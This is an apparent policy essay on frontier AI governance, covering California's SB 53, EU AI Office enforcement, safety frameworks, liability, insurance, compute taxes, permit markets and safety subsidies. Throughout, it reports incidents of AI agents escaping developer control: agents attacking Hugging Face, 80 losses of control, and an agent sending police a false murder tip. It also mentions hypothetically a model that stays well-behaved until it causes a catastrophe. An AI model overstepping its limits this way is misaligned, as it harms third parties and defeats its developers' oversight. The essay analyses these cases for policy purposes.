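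SB 53 could still help in cases like this one, because prosecutors can compare the safety practices a company has to publish with what it did. Misleading statements are a large part of California's case. The state also wants an injunction, which could require OpenAI to change how it tests models. Such an order might affect OpenAI's decisions more than a few fines of $1 million.

### Questions from Brussels

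The European Commission gained much stronger powers on 2 August, shortly after the attack became public. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in dealings with the office. On 26 August, a spokesman told MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

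Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's requests to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations.

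The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to insist on more than companies volunteer.

Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before. Exclusion from the European market could deter a company that would find a 3% fine worth paying.

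Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the July attack. It may not, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. But the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and under the code of practice they should do so throughout a model's life.

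If the exemption applies, the EU has a gap much like California's. A recall would also be useless against an unreleased model, although the Commission could threaten the company's other products if those broke the rules too.

It is also unclear how the Commission found out about the attack. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the blog post.

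The code of practice asks its signatories, including OpenAI, to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. If OpenAI sent its notice because of the code, the notice would be among the clearest effects of any frontier AI law so far, since officials in California, OpenAI's home state, said the same attack did not have to be reported there.

### Who will read the answers?

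Reviewing answers from more than 30 companies is a lot of work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. According to McNeil, the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's article includes a call for 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

There are so few frontier developers to supervise that these numbers are not absurdly low compared with those of Britain's offshore safety regulator. The numbers matter less than whether the AI Office's staff can tell a good answer from an evasive one. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who could report problems that a company's official answer leaves out.

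The Commission also has the advantage of fining developers of general-purpose models directly. Much of the rest of the AI Act depends on national authorities, which have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 countries had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, as 高 reports.

The Commission appears to have imposed no fine, restriction or recall under the rules for general-purpose models by early December. Four months is too short to tell much about how strict it will eventually be. It calls technical compliance dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when those dialogues are not sufficient.

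This patience has a downside if developers conclude that the harsher measures will never come. Mätzler described the AI Office's approach before August as "very cooperative". The formal requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready, but a developer can answer a questionnaire without changing how it tests or releases its models.

Regulators know more than they did a year ago. The Commission knows much of what it does because the AI Act required developers to notify it about their most advanced models and answer its questions. But California learned its most striking information, the 80 losses of control, during an investigation that its attorney general could have opened without SB 53.

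### The missing risk tiers

SB 53 has had a more visible effect on developers' documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the kind of document the law requires. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each danger, OpenAI is supposed to place the model in one of three risk tiers, which determines the precautions the company must take.

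The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI has since broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, all without publishing risk tiers. The allegation is especially awkward for OpenAI because one of the four dangers is loss of control, and its agents attacked Hugging Face between the June and September releases.

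OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks, "critical". It said the framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the new policy explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

OpenAI gave its own model the worst possible rating for cyber danger, which a company trying to look safe would be unlikely to do, so it was not hiding that danger. But the reply doesn't address loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. If that is right, OpenAI promised in one document to examine loss of control but based its releases on another that left it out.

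OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately and not published them. That defence would be difficult, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they make under their frameworks. But the Midas Project is a campaigning group, and only a court can decide whether OpenAI broke the law. Even if a court found three violations, the fines could total at most $3 million.

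A deeper problem is that SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says of developers that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but they must then follow those rules. A developer that promises to put every model in a risk tier can be fined when it forgets, but it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to "consider" loss of control "where appropriate". A company's lawyers may therefore prefer vague promises, even if its safety staff want precise ones.

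SB 53 limits this a little by listing subjects a framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a capability has become dangerous, but it can't make the developer set demanding standards.

### How good are the frameworks?

Most frameworks were weak before the law took effect. In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, said which capabilities would make them pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown dangers.

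The researchers also calculated that a company would score only 52% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. To score higher, it would have to invent practices that no AI developer had yet adopted, or borrow them from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

These scores measure companies' documents, not their conduct. They also depend on the criteria, since a company loses points if it rejects numerical limits on risk, perhaps because it thinks nobody can estimate the risk reliably. The scores are most useful as a baseline. If SaferAI repeated the exercise in 2027 with the same criteria, a large improvement would suggest that legal duties had made the documents better. A decline in precise commitments would suggest that lawyers had started to edit them.

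AI developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, before the laws took effect. Several had done so by the end of 2023, and others promised to at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. It found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few governments had started to require parts of it.

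The laws have made it harder for a company to drop a promise. Before 2026, a developer could revise or abandon its framework without telling anyone. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes an important change must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. Outsiders can then hold the company to its published framework, as the Midas Project has tried to do with OpenAI. Its complaint would have carried much less weight if the framework had been purely voluntary.

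OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is probably the clearest example of a document that exists because of regulation, since OpenAI describes it as explaining how its practices fit legal requirements. It also shows the risk of companies complying only on paper. If OpenAI wrote the framework for regulators and kept using the older policy to decide what to release, SB 53 added a document for OpenAI to maintain without changing its release decisions.

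### Have the laws delayed or changed a model?

The best candidate for a decision changed by these laws is OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but the public evidence doesn't show that any law was decisive. By then California was investigating the company, and the Commission's spokesman had talked about recalls. Fear of regulators may well have made OpenAI more cautious. But OpenAI cited its own standards, and it also had commercial reasons to hold the model back.

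Anthropic and OpenAI also gave outside evaluators much more access in October and November, after the Commission's requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests included questions about external evaluation. They may have prompted the change, since a company that expects a regulator to ask who has checked its models would want a good answer. But both companies also had reputations to repair after the summer's break-ins, and they might have invited the evaluators in for that reason alone.

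So far, any effect the laws have had on developers' decisions has probably come from companies anticipating enforcement. Regulators have asked questions and mentioned their powers, and companies may have adjusted in response. That would be a real effect, and in principle the best kind, because behavior changes without anyone having to impose a penalty. But it is very hard to detect from outside, because a developer can always present a cautious decision as its own idea.

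Bennear could compare factories in states with and without planning laws, but the same few frontier developers sell their models in California and Europe, so hardly any similar companies remain outside the laws. Researchers may learn more from internal emails released in lawsuits than from statistics. California's case against OpenAI could be an early source, because the court may order the company to hand over records of how it weighed safety against speed.

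### Checking what developers say

Ziosi and colleagues sum up the approach of SB 53 as "trust but verify." Developers know most about their models, so the law leaves it to them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues think this helps legislators avoid acting too late or acting too early, which could entrench bad rules.

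California has trusted AI companies much more than it has checked them. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, and the state learned about OpenAI's 80 losses of control only by investigating the company. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is a first step. They want California to increase its supply of people and organisations that can evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that take over AI research entirely.

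They also think that the choices California makes now will shape how it manages these risks for years. The state has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the reports they receive.

The level of detail in a framework matters to the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers. Detailed frameworks are easier to enforce, but if developers can still choose the details, stricter enforcement will encourage them to promise less. California could avoid this by setting minimum contents for every framework, such as a published assessment of loss-of-control risk for each new model.

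Sorting reports will matter more if the state closes the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. If five developers each had to report 80 cases of losing control of their agents, officials would receive 400 reports. Most might describe an agent that opened a website it shouldn't have, while a few might describe the beginning of an attack on a hospital. Someone at the Office of Emergency Services would need to identify the serious cases and act on them within days.

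The career moves of the report's contributors suggest that such people will be hard to hire. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has gone to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and had earlier proposed licensing private bodies to audit AI developers, now works for OpenAI.

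## Can liability, insurance, taxes and permits change what pays?

A government can make dangerous choices more expensive instead of telling developers how to work. Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Insurance turns that risk into a yearly premium. Taxes and permits put a price on an activity, such as computing, whether or not it causes harm. These tools could influence developers more than SB 53's small fines do. But courts can't collect enough money to cover the worst disasters, and a price on computing would reduce electricity use much more reliably than danger.

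### When the threat of a lawsuit works

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules as ways to control risk. Liability works better when companies know their own risks better than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest way to prevent them. It also tends to cost less to run, since courts deal only with accidents that happen. Rules work better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims might not sue.

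Suppose a safety test costs a developer $30 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1%. The test prevents $40 million of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But the developer will compare the $30 million with what it expects to save for itself.

| The developer's position | Expected saving from the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay in full and victims will certainly sue | $40 million | Yes |
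| It has only $500 million | $20 million | No |
| It can pay in full but has a 50% chance of escaping a lawsuit | $20 million | No |
| It has only $500 million and a 50% chance of escaping | $10 million | No |

In the last three cases, a rule that required the test would do better than liability.

Frontier developers know much more about their models than any official does, which is a good argument for liability. The richest could also pay for most accidents, since Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have net assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Younger developers have less, and no company could pay for a pandemic.

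The more immediate problem is that victims may not know whom to sue. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that Anthropic told the governments involved months after the incidents, which it had apparently discovered in its logs only recently. Neither incident did much damage, but if the agent had corrupted a small company's accounts, the company might never have found out who was responsible. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose any such incidents they knew about. Reporting duties like this are process rules that make liability more effective. Shavell similarly concluded that governments should often use rules and liability together.

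### Fault and strict liability

Most accident law depends on negligence, so a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Trout notes that courts tend to compare a company with the best practices in its industry. That standard is weak if every developer is rushing, because a precaution that nobody takes may not count as reasonable.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Kahn gives the example of someone who keeps a tiger. American courts also apply the rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that this existing rule should cover advanced AI, because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure.

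Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to ask whether each experiment is worth the risk, because it has to pay for every accident. A careful developer that is liable only for negligence pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to run fewer risky experiments.

Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies to compete with their customers. The open-source problem is hard to solve. A developer that gives a model away earns nothing from its users and can't stop them from misusing it, so it might not dare to release even a fairly safe model. The last worry is also plausible, because a developer that has to pay when a law firm makes mistakes using its model might prefer to sell legal advice itself.

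### The law in Europe and the United States

European law is about to become stricter for AI products. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, the EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses their money.

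The victim must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This can be very difficult with a model whose behaviour even its developer can't fully explain. The directive therefore allows a court to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and it covers products already on the market. It would not have helped Hugging Face, a company attacked by models that OpenAI was still testing.

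A separate AI liability directive would have made it easier to prove that a careless AI company had caused harm. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the law to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But van Sparrentak has identified a gap, because the AI Act's fines don't compensate victims and the Act may not cover models in testing.

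A new law would also have to divide responsibility among the developer, the company that builds a product on the developer's model and the customer who uses the product. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei of the European Parliament, who discusses the difficulty of doing this.

In the United States, courts mostly have to apply general state law on negligence and defective products, and it is unclear how they will treat autonomous agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is legally unsettled.

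Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the override included state accident law, victims could have fewer ways to sue than they do now.

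These proposals face strong opposition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. But Sam Altman of OpenAI has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a law would expose both OpenAI and its leading rivals to more lawsuits.

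### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

A developer has little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cause more damage than it could ever pay for. In the 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, when it causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The court would add punitive damages that reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took.

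Suppose a developer's carelessness creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer would go bankrupt long before it paid $10 trillion. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage. For the developer to expect to pay $1 billion, the punitive damages for the smaller accident would have to be $10 billion ($1 billion divided by 10%).

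Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would not require either. His proposal would give developers a reason to take near misses seriously. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a court could consider both the actual harm and what the same agents might have done to a hospital.

The main weakness is that somebody has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert puts it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the punitive damages in the example could be $10 billion or $100 million. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and $10 billion would be 100 times the compensation in the example.

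Weil's approach also depends on smaller accidents happening before a disaster. It should work fairly well for agents that break out of test environments, since OpenAI has already lost control of its agents many times. It would do little about a model that behaved perfectly until it caused a catastrophe, because there would be no earlier accident to take to court.

### When do insurers reduce risk?

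Liability insurance can weaken the threat of a lawsuit, because a company may take less care when an insurer will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents avert more harm than moral hazard adds. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, examined when this happens.

Insurers have good tools for preventing accidents. They can charge careless customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or leave them to pay part of each loss. In one American study, drivers who accepted monitoring in return for possible discounts became 30% safer. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums according to what it finds. Such an insurer supervises companies as a business, like the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose, but unlike them it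 also loses money when it misses a danger.

An insurer will make this effort only if it pays. Inspecting one customer with a $500 million policy is much cheaper than inspecting 5,000 customers with policies of $100,000 each. Trout also finds that specialist insurers do better than general ones, and that mutuals, which their customers own, do particularly well.

Liability law also affects whether insurance makes customers safer, because an insurer can reduce its costs either by preventing harm or by helping customers avoid blame for it. Cyber insurers have sometimes hired lawyers who hide damaging information about a client's security. Trout recommends clear, strict liability because it gives such lawyers less to argue about.

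Studies of pollution insurance support the idea that large risks get more attention. Insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made matters worse and at best helped a little. Insurance for catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm.

### Insuring frontier AI

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but only with a well-designed legal requirement. Existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A law that simply required every AI company to buy insurance would probably do little good.

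| | Requirement likely to achieve little | Requirement that Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many harms, mostly small, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophic risks, without the usual exclusions |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including a subsidiary of the developer | A financially strong insurer that the developer doesn't own |

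Insurers would probably be unwilling to provide much more than $500 million of this cover. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did, and threaten to make insurance companies pool the risk if the developers didn't.

The premium alone might not change a developer's plans. Trout estimates that insurers might charge 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. A careful developer might save $80 million by qualifying for the lowest rate, but that is a weak reason to delay a release that would earn $2 billion.

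The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter much more, because refusing a developer that couldn't operate without insurance would be something like removing it from the market. The developers in a mutual would have reason to use this power against a careless member, since they would share the cost of its accidents. But they might also protect one another. Trout warns that under negligence law, a single insurer can keep its customers' liability low by keeping the whole industry's standards low. A law that created a monopoly insurer should therefore make its customers strictly liable.

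It is also unclear whether insurers could judge the risk. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers would struggle to tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one. Trout replies that premiums based on even crude measures, such as the size of a company's operations, would make the company pay something towards future disasters. Insurers could also insist on specific precautions, as cyber insurers do by requiring customers to log in with more than a password.

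Trout's own review shows that insurers price uncertain risks fairly well if they know about them, but can suffer ruinous losses from risks they never considered, such as the September 11 attacks. Companies and governments missed that risk too. Insurance also works poorly for harms that appear decades later or that many companies cause together, because it covers only what a court would make somebody pay for.

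Even a very good insurer has limited money. Trout puts the most that any company can insure commercially at about $20 billion. For larger disasters, the government could act as the insurer and charge developers a risk-based premium, which would in effect be a tax.

### Prices, caps and permits

A tax on an activity that harms others is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. If an hour of computing does $1 of harm to other people, a $1 tax makes the developer consider that harm before using the hour. The government doesn't have to prove who hurt whom, but it must measure the activity and estimate the harm.

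A government can also cap the total and either give each company a fixed share or let companies trade permits. Suppose two companies must cut pollution by 20 units between them, and each unit cut costs the first company 10 and the second 40.

| | First firm cuts | Second firm cuts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 10 units, costing 100 | 10 units, costing 400 | 500 |
| Trading | 20 units, costing 200 | None | 200 |

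With trading, the first firm can cut 10 extra units and sell the permits it no longer needs. At a price of 25 each, it receives 250, which is more than the extra cuts cost it. The second firm pays 250 for the permits instead of spending 400 to make the cuts itself. Pollution falls by as much as it would without trading.

A tax of 25 per unit would also lead the first firm to cut and the second to pay. But if the government had misjudged the costs, and each unit cut actually cost the first firm 30, neither firm would cut. A cap would still achieve the 20-unit cut, but at a cost of 600.

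In *Prices vs. Quantities*, from 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse. Let c be how quickly the cost of each further cut rises, b how quickly its benefit falls, and σ² the variance of the government's uncertainty about costs. The expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

A tax works better than a cap if the cost of cutting each further unit rises faster than the harm each further unit does, and a cap works better if the harm rises faster. When every unit does about the same harm, a tax equal to that harm works well even if the government has misjudged the cost of cutting. When harm rises sharply above a certain level, a tax that is slightly too low could be disastrous, so a cap is safer.

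### Does computing track harm?

Weitzman's rule suggests a tax for the carbon emissions from data centres, since each extra tonne does roughly the same damage. It suggests a cap for dangerous capabilities if they appear suddenly, for example once a model becomes able to escape its developer's control. However, nobody knows how much computing a model would need to reach that point.

Trading permits for training compute would also be risky. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever factory emits it, but one enormous training run may be much more dangerous than a thousand small ones. The leading developer might buy everyone else's permits and build a larger model than its own share would allow. A fixed limit on the compute used in each run would avoid that.

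A more basic problem with a tax on computing is that the amount of computing used reflects electricity use well but danger poorly. Answering a billion homework questions takes far more computing than breaking into one power company. Anthropic described the agent that sent the false murder tip as a "non-frontier research agent". If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, so does the tax on building it. The tax would also make safety tests more expensive, and exempting them would require officials to decide which computing counts as safety work.

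Existing tax proposals aim mainly at energy use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites a proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and estimates that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer prompts. The tax on that electricity would be about $44,000 a day, or $16 million a year. This might be a reasonable charge for the pollution, but it would hardly affect a company's decision to train a larger model.

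A refundable deposit would tie a developer's costs more closely to the harm it causes. Bornstein and Bedi suggest a developer could pay one in advance and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The government would already hold the money if the developer went bankrupt. But a developer might hide an accident to recover its deposit, so the scheme would need good inspectors too.

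### A permit market for AI

Bornstein and Bedi's main proposal is a cap-and-trade scheme that would make AI more efficient. They want to reduce emissions and help universities and small companies, which can't afford as much computing as the leading developers. A government body would give large AI companies free allowances every year. Efficient companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later, and companies that exceeded theirs would pay a harsh penalty.

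The number of allowances, A, that a company receives is

A = O × B × C

O is how much computing the company does, B is a benchmark for the power each operation should need, and C is an adjustment, usually 1. A company that uses less power per operation than the benchmark has allowances left over.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company would do less computing under their permit-trading scheme. In their model, an AI model's loss is proportional to 1/xᵏ, where x is the amount of computing and k is a constant. Each operation costs a, and the company can buy or sell a permit to perform one for b. The scheme lowers the company's best amount of computing from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1 and a permit costs as much as the operation itself, the company does 29% less computing.

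The proof treats a company's allowances as fixed, but in the proposal they increase with its computing. Suppose the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computing, and an efficient company needs only 0.8. If it does 100 units of computing, it receives 100 allowances, uses 80 and sells 20. If it then doubles its computing, it will eventually receive 200 allowances, use 160 and sell 40, so its revenue from selling allowances doubles along with its power use.

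The proposal would therefore encourage efficiency without capping the industry's growth. It would reward a small company with an economical model, as Bornstein and Bedi hope. But it covers only the computing that companies use to serve customers, because Bornstein and Bedi think a limit on development would be harsh and unrealistic. The race to train larger models and internal experiments like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack would both continue.

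### Growing use and companies abroad

Greater efficiency makes something cheaper to use, so people often use more of it, an effect economists call rebound. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, yet emissions from AI keep rising because people use it much more. They cite a forecast that data centres' electricity consumption will grow by 15% a year for the rest of the decade. A fixed cap on total energy would prevent such growth beyond the limit, because permits would become more expensive until demand fell to meet it.

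Even a fixed cap on computing might not limit dangerous capabilities for long. American export controls restricted Chinese developers' access to the best chips, and DeepSeek responded with methods that let it compete with leading models at a fraction of the cost. Bornstein and Bedi think this shows that scarcity can encourage useful innovation. It also shows that developers can get around a cap by doing more with the computing they have.

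Strict limits could also drive companies abroad. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and propose preventing it with free allowances, which several carbon markets use for the same purpose. But these allowances grow with a company's computing, so the scheme is not a cap.

A government could instead tax AI where customers use it. A "token tax" on the output that companies sell, which Bornstein and Bedi also discuss, could apply to both foreign and domestic suppliers, so companies could not avoid it by moving a data centre. The tax would miss training and internal experiments, but a government could cover those by requiring developers to have insurance or pay a deposit before selling in its market. This would work better for the EU or the United States than for a small country that developers could leave with little loss of revenue.

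### Paying developers to be careful

Where legislators won't impose costs on developers, they may still be willing to offer rewards. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that rewards suit American politics because they don't slow developers down or impose compliance costs. Arbel proposes several:

- tax credits for companies that do safety research
- a tax reduction, perhaps 10%, for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate
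- priority in government purchasing and faster security clearances for developers that lead on safety
- patents on safety methods that competitors could license on fair terms
- a presidential medal and a public safety leaderboard

The tax credit for safety research is modeled on the one in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, and the 1983 credit changed where they spent it. Arbel thinks safety research needs the same incentive. OpenAI once promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave the team 1–2%.

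The credit's effect depends on its size. In the earlier invented example, a company earned €1,000 from an hour of capability work and €400 from an hour of safety work. A credit of €200 an hour would not close that gap, although it could persuade a company to do a little more safety work where the two paid nearly the same. Companies could also claim the credit for safety work they would have done anyway. Arbel argues that devising an elaborate scheme to spend modest safety subsidies on capabilities would be irrational, but a developer could simply label work that improves both as safety work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably. Arbel and the tax expert Mirit Eyal have designed audits to prevent this.

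The credit for customers has an advantage over rules for developers because it would also reward foreign companies that made their models safe enough to qualify. American tax breaks for efficient appliances similarly led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products. But nobody has a test for whether a model is deceptive that is comparable to measuring how much electricity a fridge uses.

Arbel's evidence on prestige is weaker. The estimate that the Baldrige Award, which recognises well-run American organisations, produced benefits 820 times its costs was commissioned by the agency that runs the award. Workplaces in a voluntary federal safety programme have injury rates about half their industry's average, but they need a good safety record to join. Meta's 27 private entries on Chatbot Arena are evidence against Arbel's claim that developers can't reliably game a public leaderboard.

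Arbel uses Volvo as an example of a company that gains by leading on safety. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and let its competitors use the design. But a seat belt protects the person who buys the car. Customers have less reason to pay extra for an AI model that is safer for strangers, so rewards for that kind of safety would have to come mostly from the government.

Even modest rewards could make later laws more effective. If subsidised research produced a cheap way to contain AI agents during tests, courts could start to treat using it as part of reasonable care. A developer that didn't use it would then have more trouble defending itself after an accident.

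## Can funders, buyers and researchers change what gets built?

Liability and taxes mostly change what a developer earns or owes once it has a system. Research funders, large customers and the people who write benchmarks can act earlier, while companies are still deciding what to build. Governments probably have more influence as customers than as funders, because technology companies spend far more on AI than public research funders do. A company's owners can also choose caution, but they still have to compete.

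### AI that helps workers

The economist Daron Acemoglu wants governments to steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) compares imaginary tools for maintaining aircraft. One gives instructions so simple that an airline can hire people with no special training. Another helps a qualified mechanic choose tests and repairs, completes the paperwork and provides practice cases. Both might keep the planes flying, but only the second makes the mechanic's skills more valuable.

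Acemoglu and colleagues think the market produces too few tools like the assistant, partly because managers want to depend less on skilled staff who can demand high wages. Suppose one tool would let a factory's staff produce an extra $10 million of goods. Another would reduce output by $5 million but save $20 million in wages, because the factory could hire less skilled people. The owner would gain $10 million from the first tool and $15 million from the second, and so would buy the second even though it makes the factory less productive.

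AI companies then build what managers want to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology among computer scientists, the belief that their field's highest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that American tax law makes matters worse because it taxes employers much more heavily for hiring people than for buying software. Suppose a job costs $100 before tax if a person does it and $110 if software does it. With hypothetical taxes of 30% on wages and 5% on software, the employer pays $130 for the person or $115.50 for the software, and so automates the job even though software costs more before tax. With a 20% tax on both, the person costs $120 and the software $132, so the employer hires the person. Acemoglu and colleagues would equalise the two taxes and also use research grants, public purchasing,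 antitrust enforcement and stronger rights for people whose work trains AI.

This programme could change which jobs companies automate, but it would do much less about the race to build larger models. The mechanic's AI assistant could run on the same frontier model as the software that replaces the mechanic, and it would be no safer for third parties than that software.

A subsidy for pro-worker AI would also need a definition that officials can apply. In *WTF is Pro Worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans complains that he still doesn't know what the term means after reading the proposal. Acemoglu and colleagues define it as technology that makes human skills more valuable. They count only technology that creates new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker, but an official would have to predict, before anyone has built a product, whether it will create them. An airline might buy the assistant for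 its mechanics and later discover that cheaper, untrained staff can use it.

The programme offers least on professional norms. Acemoglu and colleagues write that, as economists, they have little to say about how to change a scientific field's ideology. Other researchers have more practical ideas. Varoquaux and colleagues, for example, propose that conferences should value work on small systems.

### Public money and private money

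In *Governments Must Shape AI's Future* (2024), Mariana Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone argue that governments should help design AI markets from the start. They point to the internet, whose early designers worked with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to build a neutral network that anyone could use to offer a new service. GPS also began as a military project, and the government deliberately degraded the signal for civilians until President Bill Clinton changed the policy. Companies then used GPS to build navigation, delivery and many other services.

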